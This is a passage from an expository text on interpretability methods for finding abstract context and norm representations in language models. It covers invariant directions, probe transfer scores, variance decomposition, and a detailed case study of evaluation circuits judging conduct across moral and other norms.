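Dasgupta and colleagues search for the invariant directions instead of scoring the whole state. They start from an anchor such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect paraphrases of it and questions with a different meaning, such as one about France's currency. They then subtract the anchor's hidden state from each variant's to get a difference vector Δz, which is the size and direction of the shift in the state.

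They then summarise the two kinds of movement in two matrices:

S_sp = average of Δz Δzᵀ over the paraphrases

S_sc = average of Δz Δzᵀ over the texts with a changed meaning

The subscripts stand for "semantic-preserving" and "semantic-changing". For any direction v of length one, vᵀ S_sp v is the average squared distance that paraphrasing moves the state along v, and vᵀ S_sc v is the same for changes of meaning. The useful directions are the solutions of

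S_sc v = λ S_sp v,

where λ is the second quantity divided by the first. A large λ means that the state moves a lot along v when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does, so it expresses both halves of the requirement in one number.

Suppose a hidden state has only two directions, one for wording and one for situation, and paraphrases move it by 2 along the wording direction and 0.3 along the situation direction. The squares are 4 and 0.09. Texts about a different situation also use different words, so they might move it by 2 and 1.5, with squares of 4 and 2.25. Then λ is 4/4 = 1 for the wording direction and 2.25/0.09 = 25 for the situation direction. If we had chosen the direction that moves most when the situation changes, we would have picked the wording direction.

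#### Ten paraphrases and thousands of dimensions

Dasgupta and colleagues built 1,400 groups of 41 sentences each and used ten paraphrases from a group to find its directions. Ten paraphrases can move the state in at most ten independent directions, so along nearly all the others S_sp is zero and computing λ would mean dividing by zero. The researchers avoid this by adding a small constant ε to S_sp in every direction.

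As a result, λ can be large simply because the ten paraphrases didn't include the change of wording that would have moved the state. New paraphrases can reveal this, and the study kept half of each group for later tests. The constant ε also makes it harder to compare layers. If one layer's hidden states were three times as long as another's but otherwise identical, both of its matrices would be nine times as large while ε stayed the same, and λ could be up to nine times as large without any gain in invariance.

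In the study's illustration of depth, the leading values of λ rise through the network, with the clearest separation in the middle and late layers. The researchers compare each value with the total for its layer to reduce the bias towards deep layers. However, the illustration covers one group of sentences in one Llama model, and the directions are specific to each group, so it isn't evidence that one courtroom direction works for every hearing.

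#### Swapping the invariant part

The researchers tested whether the directions affect the output by replacing the part of an anchor's state along those directions with the same part from another text. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from a text in the same group with a changed meaning, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from another group.

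Paraphrases have a small effect partly because the method selects directions along which they hardly differ. The contrast with changed meanings is more informative, as is the result of swapping the rest of the state. That swap shifted the output noticeably even between paraphrases, and changes of meaning did not have a consistently larger effect than changes of wording. The researchers conclude that this supposedly irrelevant part of the state probably still contains some meaning.

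A researcher studying norms also has to choose the two sets of texts differently. A hearing about a mortgage and one about a parking fine differ in meaning, but both call for formal speech. To find a direction for "court", the researcher should put changes of wording and of subject matter into S_sp, and only changes of situation into S_sc. The texts in S_sp define what the direction is invariant to, so paraphrases alone can't support a claim about the higher grades of abstraction.

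### Testing a probe on cues it has not seen

A third method trains a probe to separate courts from chats using some cues and tests it on others. If the probe has learned from "Your Honor" and "plaintiff", it might face prompts that signal a court only through "bailiff" and "verdict". A convenient score is

G = (cross-cue accuracy − chance) / (same-cue accuracy − chance),

where same-cue accuracy comes from new prompts that contain the training cues. G is 1 if the probe loses nothing when the cues change, and 0 if it falls to chance.

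Suppose a probe on an early layer is right on 98 percent of new prompts with the training cues and 56 percent of prompts with unseen cues. If chance is 50 percent, G = (56 − 50)/(98 − 50) = 0.125. If a probe on a late layer scores 96 and 85 percent, G = 35/46 ≈ 0.76. Someone who compared only the accuracies on the training cues, 98 and 96 percent, would conclude that the early layer represents courts slightly better.

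#### Where the idea comes from

Neuroscientists developed this kind of test to decide when brain activity represents a variable abstractly. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, 2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct response to each image depended on a hidden context that changed without warning. The researchers trained a probe on some types of trial and called its accuracy on the remaining types "cross-condition generalization performance".

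Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary probe could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on some types of trial and tested on the others performed at chance. So information can be easy to read without having an abstract form. From 800 milliseconds before an image appeared to 100 milliseconds after, transfer to untrained trial types was lower on error trials than on correct trials in all three brain areas, while ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly.

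Bernardi and colleagues also showed this in a simulated network, which they trained to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and by whether they were greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and an ordinary probe could read every one of them from the network's last hidden layer. Only probes for the two divisions the network had learned also worked on digits left out of the probes' training.

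They also compute a parallelism score, which is high when the difference between two contexts points the same way for different kinds of trial. Yang, Saxe and Latham derived a measure of abstraction for trained networks that is the same type of cosine.

#### Transfer by depth in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts the task to text. A model is given a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether the answer was correct. At some point all the correct answers reverse. A model that only associates words with answers has to relearn each word separately, but one that infers a change of context can correct its answers to the remaining words after a single error.

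In Llama and Qwen models, the context transferred increasingly well from one pair of words to another with depth, and best in the upper third of the layers. The word remained readable with about 99 percent accuracy throughout. The upper layers therefore gained a context variable without losing the words, as one would expect if layers add to the hidden state.

These results also show that G can stay high when both accuracies fall. In sessions where the models inferred the change, ordinary accuracy in the upper layers was 92.2 percent and transfer accuracy was 91.6 percent, which gives G = 0.99. In sessions where they did not, the accuracies were 84.3 and 81.4 percent, and G was still 0.92. The two kinds of session differ mostly in how well the probe reads the context at all, and dividing by ordinary accuracy removes that difference. Anyone who reports G should therefore report both accuracies.

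Zeng and Wang then trained models to make the direction from one context to the other more consistent across conditions. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16 to 43 percent. Applying this training only to the upper layers raised accuracy the most, while applying it only to the lower layers helped little. So the geometry probably contributes to the behaviour, although such training may also change other things in the model.

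#### When transfer gives the wrong impression

A low G can result from how the researcher trained the probe. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Probes trained on a single set of questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on other sets, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several sets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The models contained information that carried over between sets, but training on one set did not favor that information over whatever else separated the answers in that set. Similarly, a probe trained only on prompts with "plaintiff" may learn the word even at a layer that also has a good courtroom variable.

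G can also be negative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a probe trained to tell whether people's own position was on the left or right of a screen. Its accuracy was 32 percent, reliably below chance, when it was applied to the position of prey they were not chasing. The neurons represented that position along a reversed axis. In a language model, a G well below zero is therefore evidence of a systematic relation, unlike a G near zero, which may mean that there is none.

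Finally, G is unreliable when there are few test prompts or when ordinary accuracy is near chance. With 100 test prompts, an accuracy of 56 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the G of 0.125 in the invented example has a standard error of about 0.10 and could easily be zero. If ordinary accuracy is 54 percent and transfer accuracy is 53 percent, G is 0.75 even though the layer hardly contains the information.

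### Splitting a state into word, class and interaction

G shows how much of a probe's success carries over to new cues. It doesn't show how much of the state is specific to a cue. The split that Houghton and colleagues applied to words like "walk" does measure this. If M is a word's average hidden state in one grammatical class, then

M(word, class) = overall mean + word part + class part + interaction

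where the interaction is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb.

The same split works for cues and situations. These invented values show how strongly a hidden state points along one direction:

| | In a hearing | Outside a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| "Your Honor" | 9 | 5 |
| "the judge" | 5 | 3 |

The overall mean is 5.5. "Your Honor" and hearings each average 7, which is 1.5 above the mean. Adding both differences to the mean predicts 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.5 for "Your Honor" in a hearing. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 0.5. Squaring each part and summing over the four cells gives 9 for the cue, 9 for the situation and 1 for the interaction, or about 47, 47 and 5 percent of the total.

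#### What the split showed

Houghton and colleagues used 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each had to appear at least ten times in each class. To keep chance differences between sentences from inflating the interaction, they divided the occurrences into two halves, estimated every part twice, and counted only what the two estimates had in common. In the deepest layers of six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the shares were:

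| Distinction | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 5–10% | 10–25% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 4–8% | 5–9% |

The class figures here follow the paper's tables, because its running text exchanges the two ranges.

At layer 0, before the model has used any context, the interaction share was below 1 percent in every case. Both the interaction share and the class share grew with depth. These shares describe only the averages. Of all the variation between individual tokens, 56 to 72 percent depended on the particular sentence, 1 to 3 percent on the class, and 2 to 8 percent on the interaction.

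With the word part and the shared class direction removed, the probe still distinguished nouns from verbs, and it also distinguished subjects from objects. Its accuracy across both distinctions was 0.80 to 0.94, versus about 0.5 with shuffled labels. The preceding text explained little of this, since a linear prediction from the previous token's hidden state accounted for only 8 to 21 percent of the interaction in the deepest layer.

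This is direct evidence that abstract and item-specific information share one representation. All the parts come from the same hidden states, at the same token and layer, whereas a word detector in one layer and a class detector in another could belong to two separate systems. The directions of the parts also partly overlap. The word and class parts are almost perpendicular to each other, but 7 to 24 percent of the interaction lies within the space they span, several times more than expected by chance.

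Grammatical classes are categories of words, though, whereas a norm concerns what a kind of situation calls for. One or two neighbouring words usually show whether a word is a noun or a verb, but it may take several sentences to establish that someone is speaking at a hearing. The study makes it plausible that a courtroom variable would share its hidden states with "Your Honor", but it doesn't show that such a variable exists.

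#### Reading the shares

A part with a small share can still be important. The shares add up to 100 percent, so testing a more varied set of words can reduce the class share without any change in how the model represents class. A later layer could also very accurately read a class direction that has a share of only 5 percent.

Detecting an interaction in a network is also weak evidence that the training data required one. The small networks with max(0, ·) activations learned artificial languages without interactions, yet the test still detected an interaction in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. However, the median interaction was only about half a percent in the widest networks.

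In the courtroom example, the main practical difficulty is that every cue has to occur both in court and elsewhere. The data must include enough uses of "plaintiff" in jokes, novels and news reports, and enough uses of "dude" in front of a judge.

### A measuring procedure

The researcher can combine the measures in a table with a row for each grade of abstraction and a column for each layer. The first step is to collect prompts set in hearings and in other settings, then sort the cues into families, such as forms of address, names for the parties, and descriptions without legal vocabulary. The researcher should train the probe on several families at once, because of the problem Cho and colleagues found, and test it on a family left out of training. Holding out whole families is stricter than holding out prompts, since a new prompt containing "plaintiff" tests only whether the probe detects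 that word.

The prompts should control for topic and format. Those set outside hearings should include legal texts, such as an article on courtroom architecture. Hearings and other settings should both appear as transcripts and as chat messages, so that the probe can't identify hearings by their layout. It also helps to run the same probe on simple word counts, on shuffled labels and on an untrained copy of the model. The researcher should take all readings at the same position, such as the last token before the reply, and choose the best layer on different prompts from those used for the final scores.

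The table below contains invented results for a 32-layer model. The first row gives accuracy, the next four give G, and the last gives the share of casual replies that turn formal after patching.

| Test | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: new prompts with the training cues | 98% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Synonyms: "claimant" instead of "plaintiff" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
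| Topic: other legal words | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Situation: hearings without legal words, jokes with them | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Norm: unfamiliar tribunals, courts that drop titles | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Causal check: patching the probe's direction | 2% | 5% | 35% | 8% |

The row for situations uses prompts in which the words and the situation conflict. A probe that relies on the words gets most of these wrong, which explains the −0.80 at layer 4. A value near zero is ambiguous because the effects of the words and the situation on the probe may cancel out, so the researcher needs to measure accuracy separately for the hearings and the jokes. A low value may also be due to the probe rather than the layer. To check, the researcher can add some conflicting prompts with other cues to the training set. If G then rises, the layer contained the information and the original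 probe had missed it.

The row for norms needs its own probe, trained to separate settings that call for formal speech from settings that don't. In this example, the probe transfers poorly at every depth to unfamiliar tribunals and to courts that drop titles. The results support a context variable for courts around layer 20 but give little reason to claim that the model represents a norm.

#### Checking whether the model uses the state

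The first five rows show only what a probe can decode. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this can differ from what a model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions falsely, then ranked sparse autoencoder features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with an existing truth probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

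Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The features that mattered only to the probe had a large effect on its reading, so a researcher who checked only that reading would have judged the intervention a success.

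An invariant representation doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found little overlap between the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the output and those that represent a concept most consistently across formats, although both sets were in similar layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions in Qwen3 14B often identified a concept's parent category reasonably well but had little effect on the words the model predicted. Li and Subramani report that steering works less well in the middle layers of models that strongly compress those layers, even though probes remain accurate there.

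For the courtroom example, the causal check patches the probe's direction from a hearing without legal words into a chat at each layer in turn, with a random direction of the same size as a control. In the invented table, the effect drops from 35 percent at layer 20 to 8 percent at layer 28. This could mean that the model had already passed the information on by layer 28, so a small effect late in the network doesn't show that the model never used it.

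The researcher should also patch the direction into jokes that contain courtroom words and check that the reply stays casual. This test is needed because an intervention's effects can spread through shared wording. When Rizwan and colleagues edited a fact in a model's weights, the model's most likely answer changed on 57 percent of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49 percent of those with different wording.

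## A worked case: how 14 models judge conduct by different norms

Liga and colleagues ran many of these checks on real models, using judgments of conduct instead of courtrooms. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word, and researchers can find attention heads and features that change this difference. The same components might be used for judgment by any norm, or merely detect the word "morally", so their effect here doesn't show that they are specific to morality.

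To separate these readings, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ in one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard.

| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential (the agent's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
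| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive (no conduct to judge) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 candidate pairs. The table includes the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with both the intended better version and the intended class (moral, another norm, or no norm). On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs for the other four norms. So if a component responds to both groups in the same way, it is not because people consider violations of the other norms, such as bad camping preparation,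 immoral.

Every phrase follows two fixed sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire bad. The prompt then ends in either "is morally" or just "is". Liga and colleagues ran these prompts through seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They scored the answer from the probabilities of the next word:

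S = P(14 approving words, such as "right") − P(14 disapproving words, such as "wrong")

preference for a pair = S(better version) − S(worse version)

They wrote down the hypotheses, and how they would read each possible result, before any model saw the new pairs.

### Ten heads that serve every standard

The candidate heads came from an earlier search on 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral ones. For each head, the researchers used activation patching to copy its output from the better version of a pair into the worse one and recorded the change in S. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones, so this criterion would classify most of the model's heads as moral.

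Nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs than on the neutral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average. When the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with pairs that also ended in "is morally" but concerned other norms, the factor fell to 1.03. The neutral pairs had a different ending and different answer words, and they described things rather than conduct. Any of these differences could have produced the original result, and a researcher who had used only the neutral pairs would have wrongly attributed it to moral content.

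To remove such overall differences, Liga and colleagues divided each head's effect on a pair by the summed effects of all heads on that pair:

share of head h on pair i = |e_ih| / Σ_h′ |e_ih′|

If one head moves the answer by 0.02 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.40, that head's share is 5 percent. The share stays the same on a pair where every effect is twice as large.

For each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had favoured moral pairs most in the earlier search and measured their share on the new pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on the others. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the others was 1.00 across the 14 models, with a 97.5 percent confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96, so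 their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. Both intervals lie within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference.

The heads are not word detectors either, since without "morally" they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. The models also depend on these heads, since replacing their outputs with average values removed a median of 23 percent of the preference on moral pairs with the cue and 18 percent without it. On pairs about other norms, it removed 28 percent with the cue and 21 percent without it. Random sets of ten heads removed about 1 percent, although in four of the 14 models at least one random set removed as much as the selected heads.

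To check whether the earlier search had missed the moral heads, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with the cue and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen the same way for the other norms had ratios of 1.01 and 1.12 for their own categories, so selecting on moral pairs did not find heads unusually specific to morality. The original ten heads also had an effect on text that the researchers did not write. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads.

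Equal shares don't prove that the heads compute the same thing for theft as for bad manners, and the researchers say they cannot yet tell exactly what a head computes. But two other results are evidence of a shared variable. The average difference in hidden state between acceptable and unacceptable versions gives a direction. The direction computed from moral pairs alone and the one computed from the other norms alone have a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. Adding the combined direction raised the model's evaluation of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases alike in all 14 models.

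#### Good and bad luck

This shared mechanism may not be about norms at all. The ten heads carried a share about a fifth smaller on the descriptive pairs than on the other norms. This could be because the heads are specialised for judging conduct, or because the descriptive pairs mention only things, such as a harvest, while the others mention something a person does. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote 58 further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is at issue.

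Without the cue, the heads carried the same share on these luck pairs as on pairs about norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95 percent interval of 0.92 to 1.09), and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things. With "morally" in the prompt, their share on luck pairs was about halfway between their shares on norms and things. The labels for the luck pairs are less certain than the rest because three language models, rather than people, checked them. Still, "evaluation circuit" seems a better name than "norm circuit", since the luck pairs involve events, such as losing a raffle, that violate no norm.

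The heads might respond only to the emotional tone of single words, since "mocking", "hacking" and "losing" are all unpleasant. Liga and colleagues wrote 73 pairs in which the two versions differ only in a neutral word such as "with" or "without", and used them to test individual neurons. Patching the ten heads on the same pairs would show whether the heads need an unpleasant word or can respond to what the whole phrase describes.

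### Features that follow the word "morally"

The sparse autoencoder features look much more like cue detectors. Liga and colleagues used 14 trained autoencoders, which they call dictionaries, from seven of the models. In each, they had found 37 to 222 features whose activity at the last token separated moral prompts from neutral ones. In the new test, the features' activity on descriptive pairs, such as one about a harvest that "is morally", was 70 to 99 percent of their activity on moral pairs with the same ending. Without the word "morally", their activity on moral pairs fell to between 1 and 33 percent of what it had been.

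Other cue words had weaker effects. In the dictionaries from deeper layers, "ethically" produced a median of 79 percent of the activity that "morally" did, "socially" 50 percent and "logically" 31 percent. So the features respond to more than one exact string, and on the scale of abstraction they are closest to the synonym grade.

There are at least three reasons not to conclude that the models only have features for moral words. The most obvious is that the researchers took their reading at the last token. In a prompt that ends in "is morally", that token is "morally", and the hidden state there almost certainly records it. When the researchers moved the cue to the front, as in "Morally speaking, mocking a crying child at the playground is", the same features showed only 18 percent of their usual activity, about the same as with no cue.

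The search also favoured word detectors. Of its 105 neutral prompts, 81 ended in "is typically" or "are typically", while all the moral ones ended in "is morally", so any feature for the last word would have passed. A second search compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms that had the same ending, and it found smaller sets of features that do respond more strongly to moral content. In 11 of the 14 dictionaries, their activity on descriptive pairs was 9 to 40 percent of that on moral pairs. However, in almost every dictionary, removing them had no measurable effect on the answers.

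The third problem is that the dictionaries miss most of what changes within a pair. Let d be the difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions, and d̂ the difference between the dictionary's two reconstructions. The researchers measured how much of the first the second captures:

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

A value of 1 means that the dictionary captures the entire difference, and 0 means that it does no better than a dictionary that gives both versions the same reconstruction. On the original pairs, the median was 0.04. On the new pairs with "morally", the average was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries. In the dictionaries that the researchers examined closely, the difference between "comforting" and "mocking" makes up 4 to 11 percent of the squared length of the hidden state at the last token, while the reconstruction error is 16 to 29 percent. The difference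 between the better and worse versions is therefore mostly lost in the error, while the word "morally" is easy to retain, which is the bias that Ma and colleagues' theorem predicts.

### Which norm is at stake

The models can distinguish the five standards, even though the ten heads treat them alike. Liga and colleagues gave each model five examples and then the phrase followed by "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the one the annotators chose on 81 to 92 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

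The answer could come from the topic, since moral pairs mention crying children more often than tents. To control for this, the researchers wrote "twins" that share the scenario and the edit but differ in who bears the consequence. In one, somebody drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, and in the other they leave their own unfastened, which is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained only on the main pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score in about 90 percent of the 35 cases. This is good evidence for a context variable more abstract than a topic, although the twins still differ in words like "child's" and most contrast morality only with prudence.

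For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers also checked whether this information is present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They used a Jacobian lens, which approximates the remaining layers with a linear map to estimate which words the model is likely to produce from a given hidden state. At the end of prompts that named no standard, the estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from pairs for the other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

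The researchers also used the lens to get a direction for the moral standard, then removed that direction or exchanged it for another standard's. This lowered the moral preference by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models when the prompt did not contain "morally". The drop cannot be an artefact of selection on the pairs, because the direction came from words such as "morality". The table compares this result with the other removals.

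| Component removed | Prompt ending | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms | Loss on descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, median of 14 models | "is morally" | 23% | 28% | 25% |
| Ten heads, median of 14 models | "is" | 18% | 21% | 14% |
| Neurons selected for a moral difference, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | "is" | 9% | none | none |
| Direction for the moral standard, seven of eight models | "is" | 2–11% | none to about half as much | 2% or less |

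The neurons seem to follow the kind of harm more than the moral standard, although their row makes them look like a small moral module. In Llama 3.2 1B, where similar neurons also seemed specific to morality, removing them lowered the preference by 5.9 percent for the moral twins and 5.4 percent for the prudential ones.

The 2 to 11 percent does not prove that models hardly use their knowledge of which norm applies, because the task gives them little need for it. Mocking a crying child is both immoral and bad manners, so a model can give the right verdict without knowing which standard it is applying. The information should matter more where norms conflict, as with a tactful lie that is polite but dishonest. A set of such conflicts would be a fairer test of the link between the context variable and the verdict.

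Information about the standard also reaches the ten heads. A classifier identified the correct standard out of five from the heads' outputs to the hidden state, with a median accuracy of 83 percent. The median accuracy was also 83 percent with the outputs of ten random heads, so this shows only that the information is widespread, not that these ten heads use it.

### How the cue and the content meet

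These results are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. Early in the network, the difference between "comforting" and "mocking" is located at those words, but by about a quarter of the way through the layers, half of it is no longer there. The last token reaches half of the eventual preference at 53 percent of the model's depth when the prompt ends in "is", and at 67 percent when it ends in "is morally". These depths are nearly the same for moral and other norms, so the timing of the verdict depends on the cue rather than the kind of norm.

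At the last token, the ten heads direct a median of 28 percent of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15 percent for the average head. They also give the edited words about twice the average head's attention. Liga and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the signals feeding these heads arrive at the edited words, 23 to 28 percent at the rest of the phrase and 21 to 30 percent at the cue. The heads' direct contribution to the answer is only about 2 percent of the total, so they act mainly through later components. A general evaluation circuit is therefore compatible with cue detectors, since it takes the word "morally" as one of its inputs, along with the conduct it evaluates.

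The cue's effect also depends on the content. Adding "morally" raised the median preference on moral pairs from 0.71 to 1.00, left it almost unchanged on other norms (0.68 and 0.69) and cut it on descriptive pairs from 0.64 to 0.37. A fixed push towards approval or disapproval would not change these preferences, because it would cancel out when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. Some of the change, however, arises only because "morally" makes the models more likely to give any verdict on moral pairs and less likely to give one on descriptive pairs.

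The features also hint that cue and content combine. The researchers counted how many features separate moral pairs from the other norms, then how many separate one half of the other norms from the other half, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. By this comparison, moral pairs stood out in only 3 of the 14 dictionaries with no cue, in 12 with "is morally", and in 9 with "Morally speaking" at the front. In the last case, the cue word is far from the token where the researchers took the reading, and the features for the word are almost inactive there. Some information from the cue must therefore have carried forward and changed how the model represented the conduct. It is less clear whether the cue brings out moral content specifically, because "is socially" made the etiquette pairs stand out in 5 dictionaries, perhaps just because the word suits them.

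#### The missing step

None of this shows that the network builds its evaluation from cue detectors. The ten heads work about as well when the prompt contains only the phrase and "is", so "morally" modifies a process that can run without it. If the network builds the evaluation from anything, it uses the words of the phrase.

In their work on refusal, Yeo and colleagues suppressed features for specific harms and measured the drop in the refusal features. The study by Liga and colleagues also lacks an equivalent experiment. It removed the features that follow "morally" but measured the effect on the answer, not on the ten heads. In Llama 3.1 8B the preference fell for every kind of pair, by 0.27 on moral pairs, 0.19 on other norms and 0.10 on descriptive pairs, beyond the effect of removing random features. In several other dictionaries it rose. The random sets also removed a smaller part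 of the hidden state, which makes the sizes hard to compare. Measuring the heads' outputs after removing the "morally" features would show how much of the cue's influence runs through the evaluation circuit.

The estimates of what feeds the heads are also limited because they rest on a linear approximation, which was poor in at least one model, Qwen2.5 3B. When the researchers patched the strongest connections exactly in four models, single connections into the heads moved the score by 0.05 or less on average. The input seems to be spread over many small contributions, with no single detector for the word "morally" activating the circuit.

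### Judging conduct and behaving accordingly

A courtroom norm concerns the model's own output, whereas these models judged someone else's conduct. A model that disapproves of avoiding a host could still write a rude message to one. The models also received plain text to complete, without the chat format that the instruction-tuned versions expect.

The one test closer to action gave mixed results. The researchers presented the two versions of each pair as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option". The models chose the better version in a median of 90 percent of pairs. Removing the ten heads reduced this preference by 24 percent on moral pairs and 21 percent on other norms, but the reduction was larger than for every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other norms. Some models may therefore use different components to choose between acts than to call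 an act good or bad.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that probes could read from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B whether sharing information was appropriate, yet the same model disclosed private information 42.5 percent of the time in 200 role-play scenarios. In the terms used here, the model has a context variable that its replies often don't reflect. A probe can separate cases that the researcher has described neatly, but in a role-play the model must also notice that the norm applies. The gap between judgment and conduct may therefore arise because the model fails to notice this.

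Researchers can trace a norm's influence more directly when the prompt states the norm. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models a country and a norm that contradicts that country's own, then blocked attention to the words stating the norm. The share of answers that resisted the stated norm rose from 18 to 58 percent in a Llama model and from 14 to 67 percent in a Gemma model. These rates are almost the same as when the prompt doesn't state the norm, so the norm reached the answer through the attention that was blocked. The models also read true and contradictory norms at the same layers. This is causal evidence only about norms that the prompt spells out, because the models did not have to infer from a situation which norm applies, as they must in a courtroom.

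### Other work on moral foundations and conformity

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about morality in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They also studied 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found separate directions for five "moral foundations" from psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a control, they used violations of social convention in the same format. In every base model, all five directions separated moral Reddit posts from this control.

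The two studies measured different things, though. Yu and colleagues asked whether hidden states contain information about the kind of norm, and Liga and colleagues also found such information. Neither result implies that separate components produce the verdicts. The separation on Reddit posts was also modest in places. The researchers report only that every direction's AUC exceeded 0.55 at its best layer (0.5 is chance).

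Yu and colleagues also added their directions to the models' hidden states and measured answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. This shows that the directions affect the output, but a direction for evaluation in general could also raise the score for care. The studies agree that instruction tuning mostly adjusts organisation that already exists after pretraining. In the work on heads, the pattern of shares across all heads correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the base and tuned versions of six of the seven models.

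In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations in small OLMo models. The probes' directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This suggests something between one moral detector and entirely separate ones. He interprets the overlap as specific to morality, relative to that set, but notes that it could be a response to emotionally charged text. The results on etiquette and prudence suggest that it could also reflect a general representation of good and bad, and only a control set of non-moral *norms* could rule that out.

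He also trained probes on dilemmas between two foundations, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Each dilemma's direction lay partly in the plane of its two foundations, 2.7 times as much as in the plane of mismatched foundations. Most of it lay outside that plane and was specific to the conflict. Houghton and colleagues found a similar split for words, into shared parts and an interaction. The geometry of these directions doesn't show that the model computes the dilemma from the two foundations.

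*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) independently varied whether a moral question was framed by rules or by consequences and whether the answer permitted or prohibited the act. One direction in the hidden state tracked the framing and another tracked the verdict, and each was nearly insensitive to the other factor. The test set used new phrasings and included cases, missing from the 227 pairs, in which the two framings call for opposite verdicts. Shi describes the result as sensitivity to a style of reasoning and declines to call it internalised normative reasoning. That seems right, because a model can be sensitive to how a question frames an act without determining which framing the situation calls for.

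Research on conformity is closer to behaviour, but it uses "normative" in a different sense. Normative conformity means going along with a group to gain acceptance, while informational conformity means going along because the others may know better. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room, after telling them that others preferred the opposite fruit. Four models conformed more when told that the ballot was public, and five did when told that the others had seen the room.

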